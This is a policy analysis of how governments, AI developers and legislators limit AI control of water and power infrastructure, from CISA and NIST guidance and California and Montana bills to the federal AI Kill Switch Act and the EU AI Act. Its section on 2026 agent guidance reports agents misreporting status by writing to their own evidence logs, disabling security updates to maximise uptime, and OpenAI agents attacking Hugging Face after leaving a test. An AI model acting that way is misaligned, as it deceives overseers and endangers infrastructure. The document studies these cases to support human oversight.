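The recommendation on data flows could restrict AI more than the one on human involvement. The agencies want operators to push data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access to the network. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and a staging area that the operator can audit.

If the waterworks followed this strictly, pressure and flow readings would pass through a one-way gateway to a computer at head office, where a model would work out a better pumping schedule. The model could not send the schedule to the pumps, so someone in the control room would have to read it and type in the new setpoints. An intruder who took over the model could still mislead that person, but could not command a pump through the AI's connection.

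The agencies only encourage this design, and it does not address AI already inside the plant. Manufacturers now build AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise operators to ask suppliers what AI their products contain and where the models run. Operators should also be able to turn off the AI features under conditions set out in the contract.

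Turning the AI off is safe only if something else can take over. The agencies tell operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and to set the performance thresholds that trigger the switch. Because an AI system also introduces new ways for the whole plant to fail, they tell operators to add these failures to their existing safety procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

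A fallback to manual control also requires staff who can run the plant without AI. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill, and may miss dangers that the AI misses. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against independent evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. They do not say how often staff should practise running the plant by hand. For a small utility with few people on each shift, regular practice may cost more than the software.

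The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. Their worked example is a system that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The main risk they give is that staff replace parts too early. In a later passage on predictive maintenance, the system has read-only access to the plant's data. This is a sensible first use of AI, but the guidance has no comparable example of the harder case, in which AI changes a setpoint and the operator has to decide how much freedom to allow it.

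The agencies acknowledge that operators would have little basis for evaluating such a system. International technical standards for AI are mostly written for office-style information systems. AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. Tools that explain a model's decisions are still being developed, and the agencies say it is unclear whether these tools will be good enough for operational technology.

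None of the guidance creates an obligation. "All actions taken under this document are voluntary", according to its disclaimer, and it does not override existing law. NERC's reliability standards, for example, are mandatory for American grid companies whether or not they follow the joint guidance. But those standards govern how well a company controls the grid, and it could in principle meet some of them, such as the requirement to keep recalculating its area control error, with or without AI.

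### Guidance on agents in 2026

In 2026, US agencies turned to AI agents, and two documents published less than a month apart took noticeably different approaches.

NIST published the first on 7 April. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a "profile", a version of NIST's risk framework adapted to critical infrastructure. They expect infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI, including in operational technology, and want the profile to give every sector "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". The note is a plan for the guidance, and they ask operators and developers to contribute examples and report problems and gaps in existing advice.

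Its eight examples of trustworthy systems include agents that respond on their own to cyber-attacks, autonomous robots and vehicles, and AI that predicts and maintains a system's stability. Only two of the eight mention people. One is an optimisation system that alerts human supervisors when conditions deteriorate, and the other is a compliance monitor with a person in the loop. For the rest, Sheh and Stanley rely mainly on engineering safeguards. The cybersecurity agents have tested guardrails, the robots have fail-safe controllers that behave predictably, and the stability software has performance guarantees that engineers can verify.

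This is a serious alternative to human approval, especially for processes too fast for people. A verified guarantee that an AI system cannot push voltage above a limit would protect a grid better than a tired operator could. But developers may not be able to provide such a guarantee for a system built on a large language model, and the note does not claim that they can.

The second document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is much more cautious. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents away from almost anything that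 could interrupt a town's water supply. Yet the agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, so some organisations had apparently exceeded these limits before the advice was published.

The six agencies are more specific about human approval than DHS was. They say that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. An organisation should base that decision on each action's likely impact and how easily it could reverse the action. The agencies' examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include resetting a system and deleting critical records.

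A waterworks might tell an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. Looking up tariffs is harmless. Moving some pumping to the night is easy to reverse the next day, unless the agent lets the storage tank run so low that the fire service has no water that evening. If the agent could decide which changes were minor, it could misjudge one and make it without approval. Under the agencies' advice, an engineer would decide beforehand which changes need approval, perhaps including any schedule that takes the tank below half full.

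Several other recommendations address failures that researchers have seen in experiments. In the simulated home, the agent that marked a broken smart plug as "online" could write to the record it then used as evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep agents from writing to logs and to compare agents' reports with independent monitoring. They also describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent at a power station could similarly skip maintenance to avoid shutdowns.

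The agencies also describe a break-in scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, emails and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done the work. An agent that controls pumps could have the same weakness. The agencies' main defence is to give each agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task ends.

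The agencies restrict agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation gives an agent more independence as it learns how the agent behaves. They do not explain how much good performance would justify giving an agent more important work. They describe their caution as provisional, advising organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. They also recognise that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which limits how much live supervision can achieve.

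The six agencies wrote mainly about information technology, and they refer readers to the December 2025 guidance for governing AI in operational technology. Their advice therefore mostly covers an agent that schedules maintenance from head office, while the December 2025 guidance is more useful once someone connects the agent to the plant's controls. The December 2025 guidance would "limit" AI control without a person in the loop, whereas the six agencies would keep agents out of high-risk work even when a person is involved.

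In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for dealing with "rogue" AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the practices as voluntary. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. This advice complements the earlier call for a fallback, because an infrastructure operator can recover quickly from a misbehaving agent only if the plant can run without it.

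### What developers allow their customers to do

A developer's usage policy can be stricter than government guidance, because a customer who breaks the policy may lose access to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken different approaches to infrastructure.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, come closest to a bar. They forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, medicine, housing and employment. The rule doesn't specify whether the review must come before the action, so it is unclear whether a waterworks could comply by checking a model's decisions at the end of each day. It also doesn't define a high-stakes decision for a pump or a power line.

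The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats infrastructure mainly as something to protect from attack. Customers may not use its Claude models to help disrupt power grids, water treatment plants or telecommunications networks, or to break into critical systems, even if a person reviews the work. A separate rule requires a qualified person to review Claude's work in certain high-risk uses that affect consumers, such as legal and medical advice, but running infrastructure is not one of those uses. A utility that let Claude adjust its pumps, without intending harm, would not obviously break either rule.

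Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in December 2024, requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm individual rights in high-risk fields such as employment, healthcare and housing. The rule seems to concern decisions about particular individuals, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. It would be hard to apply to an AI that controls a pump, even though a wrong setpoint could hurt people.

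The same utility could therefore need human review when it uses one company's model but not when it uses another's. All three companies can suspend customers who break their rules, and they use automated checks for misuse. Those checks are better at catching requests for help with an attack than at discovering how a legitimate customer has connected a model to its plant. A request for tomorrow's best pumping schedule looks much the same whether an engineer will read the answer or a program will send it straight to the controllers.

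The developer sees even less when a customer runs a downloadable model on its own computers. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask suppliers whether their AI can work on site without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud. Removing that connection closes a route into the plant for attackers, but it also removes the supplier's main way of noticing that nobody is reviewing what the model does.

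## Bills and statutes in the United States

Some legislators have tried to set by law how much freedom an AI system gets, a decision that guidance and contracts leave to operators and developers. The United States still has no general law that bars AI from running critical infrastructure without human approval. California came closest, with two bills from Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator. Both started as near-bans, but committees weakened them substantially, and they died when the legislative session ended in November 2026. Montana passed a law in 2025, but only after its sponsor removed the one strict requirement. A bill in Congress would regulate the companies behind the largest models and place no duties on most operators.

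### SB 833 and California's state agencies

McNerney introduced SB 833 on 21 February 2025. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833 Compare Versions* shows that the first text was a single sentence declaring the legislature's intent to pass a later law prohibiting AI from "making a plan or executing a plan on critical infrastructure without human oversight". A declaration of intent is not legally binding, and Californian legislators often file one as a placeholder until they have written the real provisions. The official summary left out "without human oversight", so anyone who read only the summary would have expected a complete ban.

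The bill gained its substantive provisions on 26 March. If a state agency in charge of critical infrastructure used AI, a person would have to watch the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. The bill exempted existing automated systems that were critical to the state's infrastructure if human oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". The Senate passed this version by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*.

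McNerney first broadened the bill in the Assembly. The text that went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July would have required public and private organisations to report harmful AI incidents in critical infrastructure to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They would have had four hours to report an urgent, continuing threat to the public and 14 days to report the least serious incidents. The fine for not reporting would have been at most $500 a week. Reportable incidents included any system failure that needed manual intervention to restore service, which could have covered a good deal of routine control-room work. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the reports would contain trade secrets that the state might fail to protect. McNerney dropped the reporting rules, and the committee approved the rest of the bill 15–0 on 16 July.

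The committee's amendments also replaced the March exemption. In the last version, from July, which AGORA's *California SB 833* reproduces, an agency could review an AI system's actions periodically if prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The new exception was easier to qualify for, because it applied to any AI system, including one that an agency had yet to buy, and because disruption is a lower threshold than destabilisation. But it still required a person to monitor the system in real time, whereas the March exemption had required no supervision.

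The agency's own oversight staff, who might be a single employee, would have decided whether approval was too disruptive, without needing any outside body to agree. The main chance for anyone else to notice a doubtful decision would have been the summary of an annual assessment that the agency sent to the state's Department of Technology.

Systems already in use in California suggest how this might have worked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the state transport department had installed AI-powered traffic signals in a few pilot corridors to adjust their timing to live traffic. Nobody could sensibly approve every change, so the department would almost certainly have chosen periodic review. The state fire department uses AI to spot wildfires in camera images and told legislators that people already oversee its AI tools. The duty to approve actions in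 advance might therefore have applied mostly where agencies were already doing something similar.

The committee had another reason to worry about letting agencies classify their own systems. When the Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies about "high-risk" automated decision systems, all 198 that replied said they had none. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in infrastructure. The survey's definition focused on decisions about people, such as access to housing, credit or health care, so an agency could truthfully leave out a traffic signal or a wildfire camera. Even so, the result shows how much a rule of this kind depends on what agencies think it covers.

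SB 833 would also have left out much of the state's infrastructure. It applied only to state agencies, so a private power company or a city waterworks could have let an AI system run its control room without violating the bill.

Cost was the next obstacle. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated in August 2025 that complying might cost agencies a combined tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six more staff, costing about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, including training and monitoring software. Real-time monitoring is expensive for any system that runs continuously, because keeping one person at a screen for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees.

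The committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it keeps costly bills until it decides on them together, and then postponed the next hearing. Almost a year later, on 13 August 2026, it held the bill "in committee and under submission", according to CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a database of Californian legislation. That kept the bill from a vote of the full Assembly. The record includes no reason, though cost is an obvious possibility. The bill's deadline for agencies to comply, 1 July 2026, had passed by then.

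### SB 1011 and the power companies

McNerney introduced SB 1011 on 10 February 2026, before that decision. In *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, DiFeliciantonio (2026) described the bill as a second try. It covered private and public electricity and gas utilities. Its sponsors were labour unions, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, a union of engineers and scientists, and three branches of the Utility Workers Union of America.

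The February text came closer to a working ban than any version of SB 833, and no other American bill seems to have proposed a stricter rule. It barred utilities from using a high-risk system unless a person reviewed and approved its output. It also banned high-risk systems that could act or update records on their own. The high-risk category covered most control-room work, such as switching power lines, rerouting power, and changing setpoints, valve positions and alarms. A licensed engineer had to approve anything that amounted to an engineering decision. Before using a system in live operations, a utility would normally have had to run it in staging mode for 18 months, with people approving every change.

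Most of the bill's problems arose because it covered automated decision systems whether or not they used AI. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications warned in *SB 1011* (2026) that the bill would have applied to automatic reclosers, devices that cut the power to a faulty line and restore it if the fault clears. It would also have applied to valves that shut off gas after an earthquake. If a recloser had to wait for approval, a fallen line could stay live over dry grass. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill "a de-facto ban" on automated decision systems by public utilities. The bill also left unclear whether equipment already in service would have to go through the 18-month trial.

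The committee also found a problem with the bill's deadline for incident reports. The bill gave utilities 24 hours to report certain failures, but state rules already required them to report the most serious accidents within two working hours, or four hours outside the working day. The bill could therefore have created a looser deadline alongside the existing one.

McNerney agreed to rewrite the bill, and the committee passed it 13–3 on 13 April. The new version dealt only with AI models. It told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's privately owned utilities, to adopt standards by 1 January 2028. Publicly owned utilities would have to adopt consistent policies of their own, as would community choice aggregators, local bodies that buy electricity for residents. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB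 1011* (2026), the commission had to set requirements for human review and approval of any AI system that did one of the following:

- made or directly carried out operational decisions without a mandatory approval step in the workflow;
- produced recommendations that the utility had configured to take effect automatically, with nobody reviewing each case;
- performed an act that could directly and foreseeably injure someone, interrupt service or affect public safety.

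Suppose a utility buys software that reroutes power around a damaged line. If the software opens and closes switches by itself, it meets the first test. If it produces a plan that another program carries out automatically, it meets the second test. If a control-room operator must approve each plan, it meets neither, although the third test might still apply because a switching error can black out a neighbourhood.

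This April text was already weaker than the February version, which required a person to approve the outcome that a system produced. The April text required review and approval of the model, and the commission could have met that requirement by having an engineer approve the software once, before the utility turned it on. The text set tests that reviewers had to pass, including whether they had enough time and were free to refuse, but it left open what they would be reviewing.

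The Privacy Committee passed this version 7–2 on 20 April. The Appropriations Committee amended it again on 14 May and passed it 5–2. The amendment replaced the list of triggers and the tests for reviewers with an instruction to the commission to identify uses of AI that were high-risk, safety-sensitive or would have "a material operational impact", and to set requirements for human review and approval of those uses.

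| | February | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Automated decision systems, with or without AI | AI models | AI models |
| What needs human approval | Everything a high-risk system produces | Models that act automatically or could cause injury or an outage | Uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important |
| Systems that act independently | Banned if high-risk | Allowed if they meet the commission's requirements | Allowed if they meet the commission's requirements |
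| Trial before live use | Normally 18 months | None specified | None specified |
| Who settles the details | Mostly the legislature | The commission, within a list set by the legislature | Mostly the commission |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations said in *SB 1011* (2026) that the changes would give the commission more flexibility and lower its costs. It expected the remaining cost to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, paid by customers through their bills. That was a small fraction of the estimate for SB 833, partly because the new figure covered the commission's work but not what utilities might spend on reviewers.

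There was a real argument for flexibility, since the legislature had just tried to list dangerous systems itself and had included the recloser. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 1011* (2026), suggested that the commission might have to judge uses of AI case by case so that human review did not hinder software that improves safety. It reported early signs that AI tools for inspecting equipment and watching for smoke were reducing the number of wildfires that utilities start. The commission could also have been strict. "Material operational impact" might cover nearly everything a control room does, and the commission could have banned any model it found would harm safe, affordable and reliable service.

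Under the April text, a utility that planned to let software act automatically would have known from the law that the commission had to set conditions. Under the May text, it would have had to wait for the commission to decide, possibly until 2028.

The opponents found the May text too inflexible. They included two large private utilities, San Diego Gas and Electric and Southern California Gas, several public utilities, the state's licensing board for engineers, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which still considered the definition of AI too broad. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents publicly owned utilities, argued that the bill would extend the commission's power over utilities that answer to locally elected officials. It also pointed out that a utility with no AI would have to write a policy on AI.

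The unions raised concerns about both safety and jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions shared the worry about AI in unfamiliar conditions, and said that even a small mistake in a map or a set of records can lead to a gas leak or a wildfire. It also feared that utilities would replace experienced engineers and field staff. The two concerns overlap, because a utility that dismisses the people who know how to run its network by hand loses its manual fallback. But some of the February provisions dealt more with employment than with control of the grid. They would have required utilities to give unions 180 days' notice of any system that materially changed people's work, and to try retraining or redeployment before laying off certain technical staff.

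Only Republicans voted against SB 1011 in the three committees. No senator had voted against SB 833, perhaps because it put duties on state agencies and none on companies.

On 28 May, McNerney asked the Senate to move SB 1011 to its inactive file, which holds bills that are ready for a vote but that their authors do not want to bring up. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* lists no action after that date, so the full Senate never voted on the bill. SB 1011 and SB 833 both lapsed when California's two-year session ended on 30 November. The legislature did pass another of McNerney's AI bills, SB 813, on assessing AI systems, which became law on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

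The utilities commission may not need a new law to regulate how utilities use AI. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted that the commission already has broad authority over the safety of gas and electricity service, though it has not adopted safety rules specific to AI and may not know which models every utility uses. The commission could start by asking utilities for that information.

### Montana's shutdown rule and its copies

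Montana's law came out of a campaign against regulation. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats the use of computers as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. It allows government to restrict lawful private computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, who introduced the act as SB 212, nevertheless included a section on critical infrastructure that AI controls "in whole or in part".

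As he first wrote it, that section would have required anyone who used AI in this way to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt, have a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI, and review and test their plans every year. The section did not require human approval, so a waterworks could have let AI run its pumps all night as long as its staff could take back control. But the section would have made compulsory what CISA and its partners later recommended as voluntary good practice.

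Zolnikov then requested an amendment that removed all of this, as the Montana Legislature's marked-up copy of the bill shows. The act now requires the organisation using the AI to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider guidance such as NIST's risk framework. The organisation may instead use a plan it has prepared under federal requirements.

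The act sets no deadline for writing the policy, does not require the organisation to send it to a regulator, and includes no penalty for not having one. The duty applies only where the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. A waterworks could connect an AI system to its pumps in January and write the policy in the summer. If the policy included no fallback, a court might find it unreasonable, but someone would first have to bring a case. Writing the policy later lets staff take account of how the system behaves, but by then the operator has already made its biggest decision, which is whether to connect the AI at all.

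The act could also make a stricter rule harder to introduce. Zolnikov's original text listed the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control as one of the compelling interests that can justify a restriction. The enacted text lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency or city that required human approval could still defend its order, but it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Opponents could argue that a risk management policy is such a measure. Unless the legislature amends the act, a bar on autonomous control would be harder to defend legally in Montana than in a state with no law on the subject.

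Legislators elsewhere have copied the act. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, House Bill 392, is a little stricter about infrastructure. An operator would have to put its policy in place "before or within a reasonable period after" it starts to use the AI, and the policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, whereas a policy under Montana's act need only consider one. Ohio's bill exempts AI that only implements decisions a person has already made, so a system whose actions a person approves beforehand might need no policy. Both texts refer to an international AI standard numbered 4200, which is probably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

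Ohio's bill would make it easier to later bar AI from operating critical infrastructure on its own. It lists the "continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities" as a compelling interest, which is a much better basis for requiring human approval than the corresponding item in Montana's list. Its limits would also bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature. The House Technology and Innovation Committee has approved the bill, but it does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the session ends at the turn of the year.

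New Hampshire's version, HB 1124, passed the state's House unanimously in early 2026 and was before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 21 April. It builds on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts conservative legislation for use in many states. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter to the committee from ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, lists fraud, deepfakes and nuisances from data centres as examples of what the state could still regulate. These match three of the four interests in Montana's list, but the letter omits the fourth, the risk policy for infrastructure.

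ALEC Action also told the committee that the bill fitted President Trump's AI Action Plan and his National Policy Framework for AI. A presidential policy cannot override state law without an act of Congress or a federal rule made under one. No such act aimed at state rules on AI in infrastructure appears to have passed by early December 2026, but a future one could override the bars that states are considering. Montana's act would probably survive, because it yields to federal law and requires so little of operators.

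### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their federal bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill would not stop a water or power utility from giving AI control of its equipment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain an off switch if they offer a very large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, would update these definitions every year. The small pre-trained models in some programmable logic controllers would fall far below the threshold, as would a controller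 that a grid company trained for its own use.

A company covered by the bill would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The secretary could then order it to take action in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

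The incidents covered by the bill include unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One of the bill's examples is an AI that disobeys instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, with no minimum amount of harm required. An agent that changed a water pump's setpoint against instructions could therefore qualify even if the town's water supply was not interrupted.

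The definition fits the Hugging Face attack less well. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were undergoing a test when they attacked. A lawyer for the government could argue that the exception covers only what happens inside the test, which the agents had left. The printed text is dated 13 July, ten days before the sponsors introduced it, so they may have written the exception without this case in mind.

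*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives a second reason for the bill. The Commerce Department had recently used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, which Lieu's office considered an awkward way to do it. The government can already stop some models, and the bill would give it a clearer procedure. Supporters include the advocacy groups ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Lieu's office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, though agreeing on when to use it would be harder. The bill has no general clause overriding state laws on AI, so it could operate alongside a rule like SB 1011. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on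 3 January 2027.

Shutting down an AI model for safety could itself cause an infrastructure outage. If a hundred waterworks ran their pumps with agents built on the same hosted model, an order to shut down that model would stop all the agents at once. Supporters of a bar on autonomous operation fear this kind of simultaneous failure.

The bill partly addresses this danger. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". The secretary must also consider a graduated scale of responses, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The clause on emergency orders does not repeat the requirement about infrastructure and requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. The developer would have to notify its customers of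 an order as far as practicable, but they might not hear before the model stopped.

A developer can keep an earlier version of its model ready, but it cannot supply a waterworks with conventional controls that work or staff who know how to run the pumps by hand. Only the waterworks can arrange those, and the bill would not require it to. Zolnikov's original section would have required the operator to do so.

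## Rules in Europe and Asia, and international calls for limits

Unlike Congress and California, the European Union has passed a binding law on human oversight of AI in infrastructure. The AI Act of 2024 allows AI to run infrastructure under certain conditions, which cover fewer systems than one might expect and do not apply until December 2027. South Korea's law has applied since January 2026. China and the United Kingdom have relied more on security law and official advice.

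### What the EU Act covers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans the worst uses, such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. It does not ban AI from running a power grid or a waterworks. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left infrastructure in the "high-risk" class. *Risk levels of AI systems*, by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, describes high-risk systems as "not prohibited per se". Companies may sell and use these systems if they meet the Act's requirements.

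Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its infrastructure entry covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, according to Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*. AI in railways and aircraft can also be high-risk, under separate rules for regulated products.

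Which systems the rule covers then depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's recital 55, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its two examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres. A data centre can still process data with a broken fire alarm, but a fire would then do more damage.

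This description fits a safety instrumented system, such as separate equipment that shuts off the chlorine when a detector finds a leak, but it fits ordinary control systems poorly. If a waterworks replaced the controller on its main pump with a learned model, the plant could not supply water without it, so the model would be necessary for the system to function. Read literally, the recital would classify AI that monitors the water pressure as high-risk but not AI that controls it. The distinction was partly deliberate. While the Act was still a proposal, members of the European Parliament worked on separating the systems that manage infrastructure from their safety components, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure*.

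### Saving electricity or preventing an accident

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The company that provides the system determines that purpose. AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

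Suppose a waterworks uses AI to move pumping to the night, when electricity is cheap. The supplier designed the system to save money, so it has no safety function. If an independent float switch starts the pumps whenever the storage tank runs low, a bad schedule mostly just wastes electricity, and the system probably falls outside the high-risk class. Without the switch, the same schedule could leave the fire service without water, and the overriding paragraph should bring the system into that class. The supplier could still object that Annex III covers only systems "intended" as safety components, and that it never intended this system as one. The legislators' choice to override the exclusion suggests that the supplier would lose, but no court has had to decide the question.

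The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already published its own interpretation in May 2026, in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the final text of the amendments. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft high-risk guidelines*, gave the end of 2026 as the target for adopting a final version.

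McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, calls the draft's approach "a narrow gateway". A high-risk system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a danger, limiting harm, or supervising another system that does so. Systems that only inform, support or optimise are outside, as are systems used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples on both sides of the line:

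| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but changes no signals |
| Water and gas | Acts as a pressure sensor for drinking water | Predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline that has separate safety systems |
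| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand |

The traffic examples are the clearest. Software that changes the lights can cause a crash, while software that only draws a chart leaves the decision to someone else. California's pilot traffic signals would therefore count as high-risk in Europe, although SB 833 would probably have let the state review them periodically.

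The electricity examples are much harder to apply. An anomaly detector is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution. But the Service Desk also lists a detector as not high-risk if a control-room operator checks its findings, because it only enriches that person's decision. The same product could fit both descriptions. In another example, AI forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disturb the electricity supply, but does not class the system as high-risk because the link to harm is not direct enough. The harm from a blackout often comes at the end of a chain of events, as it did in Spain, so a test that requires a direct link will tend to miss it.

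McCann FitzGerald notes that the draft also limits the high-risk category to AI used by "critical entities", which national governments designate under a separate EU directive on resilience. If two waterworks buy identical software and only one has been designated, only that one is using a high-risk system. Operators need not tell suppliers that they have been designated. They can instead write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract, so a supplier may learn of its obligations from a tender document.

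### The duties on human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

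- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This amounts to live supervision. Nothing on the list requires anyone to approve an action before the AI carries it out. The same article has such a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, but not for infrastructure. Users of identification systems generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

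The stop requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act suits traffic lights, which can flash amber, better than a power grid, which has no safe state to halt in. The article does not mention keeping the service running. A provider might well need a fallback to satisfy the words "safe state", but the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, though voluntary, is more explicit about the need for one.

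Under *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The 2025 paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act depends too heavily on providers to deal with over-reliance on AI, even though the setting in which people work also contributes to it.

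Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Operators restored the Spanish grid in less than a day, so a lawyer could argue that a similar blackout caused by AI was reversible. Such a blackout would still be reportable if it led to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment, as a national blackout almost certainly would. A brief local outage might go unreported, although regulators could learn a good deal from it.

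Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### A later start, and an exemption for older systems

None of these duties applies to infrastructure yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, without which companies could not tell how to show compliance. EU legislators also cited national authorities that were not ready.

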